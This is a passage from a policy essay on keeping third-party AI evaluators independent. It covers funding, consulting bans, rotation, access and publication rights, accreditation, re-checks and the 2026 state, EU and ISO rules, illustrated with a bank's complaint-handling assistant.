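Paying evaluators from a pooled fund would achieve little if the integrator could still choose the most lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues would give the choice to a committee whose members serve fixed terms and disclose conflicts of interest. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan that specifies the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence they need. The committee would discard inadequate plans before comparing prices, so that the cheapest bid would not win automatically. The integrator could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement.

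The evaluator would then have to please the committee instead of the client. That is probably an improvement, though a committee may prefer familiar methods or firms whose reports never cause a dispute.

Tying payment to the approved plan also makes unexpected findings harder to pursue. Under the proposal, the evaluator must document and justify any departure from its plan, and an outside body must review changes to the scope or budget. These rules help stop an evaluator from skipping tests or inventing results. But an evaluator that notices in its second week that the assistant confuses British and American dates would have to justify investigating it. Setting aside some days in every plan for unexpected findings would reduce this problem.

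Delay is a more serious objection. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release a new model about every two months on average. If bidding took three weeks, approval one week and testing four, the next model might arrive at the same time as the report. A standing list of approved evaluators could save most of the first four weeks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also suggests template contracts and a dedicated company liaison, which would help evaluators start sooner.

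### Bans on other business

Kalkar and colleagues would bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They base this on the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which stops auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. A broad version of the ban would have prevented Accenture from evaluating Anthropic while helping to promote its tools.

Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron is the usual argument for such bans, but research on larger groups of companies is less clear. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found that US companies that paid their auditors relatively more for non-audit services showed more signs of manipulated earnings. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant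 link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a struggling company might fail. They suggested that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than to gain by staying quiet.

Neither study was an experiment, and companies that buy a lot of consulting may differ from others in ways that also affect their accounts. The second result is less reassuring for AI than for accounting, because its explanation relies on lawsuits and established reputations. A new AI evaluator may have little reputation to lose, and it is unclear who could sue it over a poor report.

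A ban on consulting for the developers it evaluates can also make an evaluator more dependent on its remaining income. Because there are only a few leading developers, a firm that evaluates all of them would lose most of its potential consulting clients, and each evaluation contract would matter more to its survival. The ban therefore works better if the developers don't award those contracts.

### Rotation and cooling-off periods

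Koivula and Tlaie recommend replacing an assessor after a set period, just as UK law requires listed companies to change their audit firm at least every 20 years. Rotation limits how long a comfortable relationship can last, and an auditor who knows a successor will soon read the files has more reason to be careful.

However, new auditors seem more likely to miss fraud. In *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraud in US companies' accounts was more likely during an auditor's first three years with a company, but found no evidence that it became more likely when the same auditor stayed for a long time. Some companies may have changed auditors because they had something to hide, so inexperience isn't the only possible explanation.

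Italy provides a better test because its law forced listed companies to change auditors after nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. Rotation also brought extra costs.

This problem might be worse for AI evaluators, since developers' internal systems are unfamiliar and change quickly. METR needed detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure to find the flaw in the company's monitoring. Replacing part of a team at a time would preserve some of that knowledge. If a six-person team replaced two members each year, nobody would stay longer than three years, but four members would always have at least a year's experience.

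Cooling-off periods delay moves between evaluators and companies. A waiting period for a developer's former staff stops them from judging their own recent work, and one for evaluators who want to join the developer gives them less reason to use an evaluation to impress a future employer. Both reduce the supply of qualified people in a field that already has few. With a new model every two months, someone who waits a year also returns with knowledge about six models out of date.

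### Guaranteed access and publication

An evaluator with secure funding can still lose its access. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the evaluator would state what information it needs, an oversight body would decide whether the request was proportionate, and an arbitrator would issue binding rulings on disputes. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar procedure for researchers who want data from online platforms. The researchers must show that their request is necessary and proportionate, and the platform may propose other data that would serve the purpose.

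If information was still missing, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the integrator could no longer pass the evaluation by withholding its logs.

A right of access is of little use if the organisation that must provide the data doesn't have it. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency depended on a private company, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests about an algorithmic system it used. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency failed to provide it completely, credibly or on time. Kalkar and colleagues cite this case to argue that developers should have to give information to the evaluators of products that others build on their models. Under such a rule, the bank's evaluator could learn from the developer which version of the model the assistant used, even if the integrator didn't know.

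Their rules on publication are more cautious. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, and regulators or courts would too if corrective action were necessary. The bank would see findings about its own use of the assistant but not the developer's trade secrets. The public would get a structured statement with the evaluation boundary, the overall result and its limitations.

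These rules would stop a company from suppressing a finding, but outsiders could not check the evidence behind it and would have to trust the oversight body. That would not satisfy those who want embedded evaluators to publish their evidence.

Leaks are the main drawback of wider access. Kalkar and colleagues propose vetting evaluators' security, keeping sensitive material in controlled environments that limit copying, and revoking the designation of any IVO that mishandles it. They admit that nobody has established how much protection is right. A company might also try to get rid of an evaluator by accusing it of a leak, so someone other than the company would have to decide whether a leak had occurred.

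### Accreditation and capture

An accredited evaluator still depends on paying clients, but it also risks losing its accreditation if its work is poor. Kalkar and colleagues propose a designation body that would approve each IVO for particular kinds of work. An IVO approved to evaluate AI tutors in schools, for example, would not automatically be approved to test hacking skills. The body would review a random selection of each IVO's evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and any that attracted credible complaints. An IVO with serious or repeated failings would receive no new assignments and could lose its designation.

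They also suggest proficiency tests like those for forensic laboratories. An evaluator would receive cases with known answers, ideally mixed into its ordinary work so that it couldn't give them special attention. If a tester planted 20 wrong deadlines among the bank's complaints and the evaluator reported 8 of them, its detection rate for that kind of fault would be about 40%. A declaration of interests can't provide that information. The test would cover only the kinds of fault that someone had thought to plant.

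Kalkar and colleagues say there are not yet any criteria or bodies for certifying AI evaluators. The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar point when it opposed a bill to create a register of AI auditors. Citizen Portal, which reports on legislative hearings, quotes the Chamber's representative calling the bill "premature" and warning that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust". A supporter replied, in effect, that business already depends on audited accounts. That is true, but AI evaluators don't have settled methods as accountants do.

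A licensing body is also open to capture, because it needs expert staff and many experts have worked for developers or hope to. It could also protect established evaluators by setting requirements that small newcomers can't afford to meet. To address these risks, Kalkar and colleagues propose that legislators decide which systems need checking, standards bodies write the criteria, and the designation body never carry out evaluations. Small evaluators would face less paperwork, and newcomers could apply for grants.

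The fund administrator would have its own governance but would sit within the designation body, which looks like a weakness in this design. A company with influence over that body might therefore gain some influence over both the licences and the money.

### A second evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues would use the fund's reserve to hire a separate panel when someone disputes a finding. That helps when the integrator objects to an unfavourable report, but a company won't dispute a report that is too favourable. Random re-checks, like those in Gujarat, can catch overly favourable reports as well.

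Suppose the bank's evaluator had marked 5 wrong replies out of 300 as correct. A second evaluator who retested a random 60 would have about a 67% chance of including at least one of them, or a 20% chance if there were only one. The re-check costs much less than a full repeat, and the first evaluator can't tell which replies the second will choose.

The second evaluator will still miss the error if it uses a grading model with the same blind spot, or if it reads a log that the integrator has already corrected. In a small field, the two firms may also expect to check each other's work again, which gives each a reason to be lenient.

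### What the rules require in late 2026

Existing rules adopt only some of these safeguards. The table covers three US state laws, a European code, an international standard and a voluntary agreement.

| Rule | Who pays | Control of records | Deployers and integrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law) | The assessed company may pay, but not according to the result | No rule on the assessed company's logs | May hire an IVO but don't have to |
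| California AB 1405 (law) | The audited company may pay a reasonable fee | The auditor keeps its evidence for ten years and discloses any gaps in it | Covered when an audit concerns their compliance with state law |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | The developer hires an auditor who must be financially independent | The main criteria concern the auditor's competence and finances | Not covered |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary way to comply with a law) | Not settled | Not settled | Not covered |
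| ISO/IEC 42006 (standard) | The client pays the certifier | The certifier relies partly on the client's records | Can seek certification |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No binding rule | No binding rule | Not covered |

None of these rules appears to disqualify an evaluator for using the same model family or tools as the system under review. California's agency could add such a condition, because AB 1405 lets it adopt further professional standards.

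#### California

Both California laws passed in September 2026. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028. It must consider whether an IVO is independent of the company it assesses in its operations and management. A strict reading of this requirement could exclude an embedded team that works on a developer's computers. Each IVO must also report each year any funding changes that affect its independence.

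An early draft made certification a defence against claims for injury or damage. A later draft created a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The final law says only that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This weaker protection gives companies less reason to seek an audit voluntarily, but also makes a lenient audit less valuable to them. Some risk of industry capture remains because the working groups that advise on the criteria must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

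The second law regulates people who audit compliance with state law. They must register from 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not review systems they helped to design or run, and they may not assign anyone to an audit who held a responsible role in its subject matter at the audited company during the previous 12 months. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the audited company during the audit.

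Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped that rule, so an auditor can now seek one immediately after writing a favourable report. The law does protect an auditor's own staff if they report misconduct to the authorities.

AB 1405 has two further limitations. The auditor must give its report to the audited company, but the law doesn't require publication. The auditor must also, where appropriate, describe measures that would fix each deficiency. If the company follows that advice, the same auditor may assess its own recommendations a year later. The ban on self-review covers what an auditor "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated", which may not include a recommendation.

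Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This avoids duplicate rules, but those standards don't cover shared AI models. The register also costs money to run, and the state agency estimated that an earlier draft of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

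#### Illinois

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory for large frontier developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the third state to impose safety duties on such companies, after California and New York, and the first to require annual independent audits. The governor signed the law in July 2026. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first meets the law's threshold (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, 2026).

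The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including its duty to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer with a weak framework might therefore pass the audit by following that framework carefully. The developer also hires the auditor, so it can still look for a lenient one. The financial independence requirement presumably rules out ties other than the audit fee, since it would otherwise exclude every auditor that a developer paid.

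In the text from the Illinois General Assembly, a developer doesn't "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party mainly for research or evaluation. This helps evaluators because the developer can allow early tests without taking on duties that apply only to deployment.

There may not be enough auditors ready by the law's start date. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, that date leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a member of the public who suspects a poor audit can't sue under it.

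#### Europe, ISO/IEC and the White House

The EU's Code of Practice offers developers of general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models that pose systemic risks. One exception covers a company that searches early but finds nobody suitable. This is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it means that a shortage of them reduces the outside scrutiny a model receives.

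The clause doesn't settle when a paid evaluator stops being independent. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office invited experts to a workshop on this subject, planned for July. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) says their views would inform the development of requirements for independence and qualifications.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to bodies that certify AI management systems, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. It builds on a general standard that bars certifiers from advising clients on the management systems they certify. The bank could learn from a certificate that the integrator has a procedure for testing updates, but not whether the assistant gets the ombudsman deadline right.

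In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force. Kalkar and colleagues compare this kind of self-regulation to the credit rating market before 2008.

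#### Pilots and bills

Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that creates a pilot with up to five approved IVOs. Companies that pass an IVO's checks can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

Three further proposals were not law as of October 2026, according to Kalkar and colleagues:

- **Ohio's HB 628**, a bill from December 2025, would create a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if an IVO lost its independence.
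- **The FRONTIER AI Act**, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO with a licence from the Department of Commerce.
- **The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act**, a discussion draft from June 2026, would also provide for assessments twice a year. It would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct.

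That last protection might persuade more firms to become evaluators. But if fear of lawsuits helps keep financial auditors honest, as DeFond and colleagues suggested, the protection would also remove a reason for evaluators to be careful.

Most of these rules concern catastrophic risks from frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues point to a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress, under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The harm to a customer who loses the chance to go to the ombudsman is far below that threshold. Even if the bank were in California or Illinois, none of the three state laws would give its evaluator a general right to see the integrator's logs. New York City imposes duties on organisations that use AI, but only in hiring. The bank would therefore have to secure its evaluator's rights by contract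 before it agreed to buy the assistant.

### When internal testing is enough

Kalkar and colleagues would make outside evaluation compulsory only for riskier uses of AI. Requiring it for every tool would waste scarce evaluators' time on systems that can do little harm. They would judge risk by how severe and reversible the harm could be, how many people it could affect and how vulnerable they are, how much the system does on its own, whether it uses sensitive data and whether people can challenge its decisions. For other uses, a developer's own tests or existing rules for the industry may be enough.

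They cite a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones in which respondents thought IVOs useful mainly for high-risk systems. Respondents rated a mix of IVOs and other checks at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms. The survey collected opinions about likely performance and did not measure how many faults each approach finds.

The bank could apply this distinction within a single product. If the assistant only sorted complaints into folders, and staff read every complaint the same day, a mistake would usually waste a few minutes, so the bank could test that function itself, using its own records. But if the assistant wrongly tells customers whether they can still go to the ombudsman, they may permanently lose that right and never discover the mistake. The bank could spend its outside evaluation budget on that function and have someone other than the integrator choose the evaluator.
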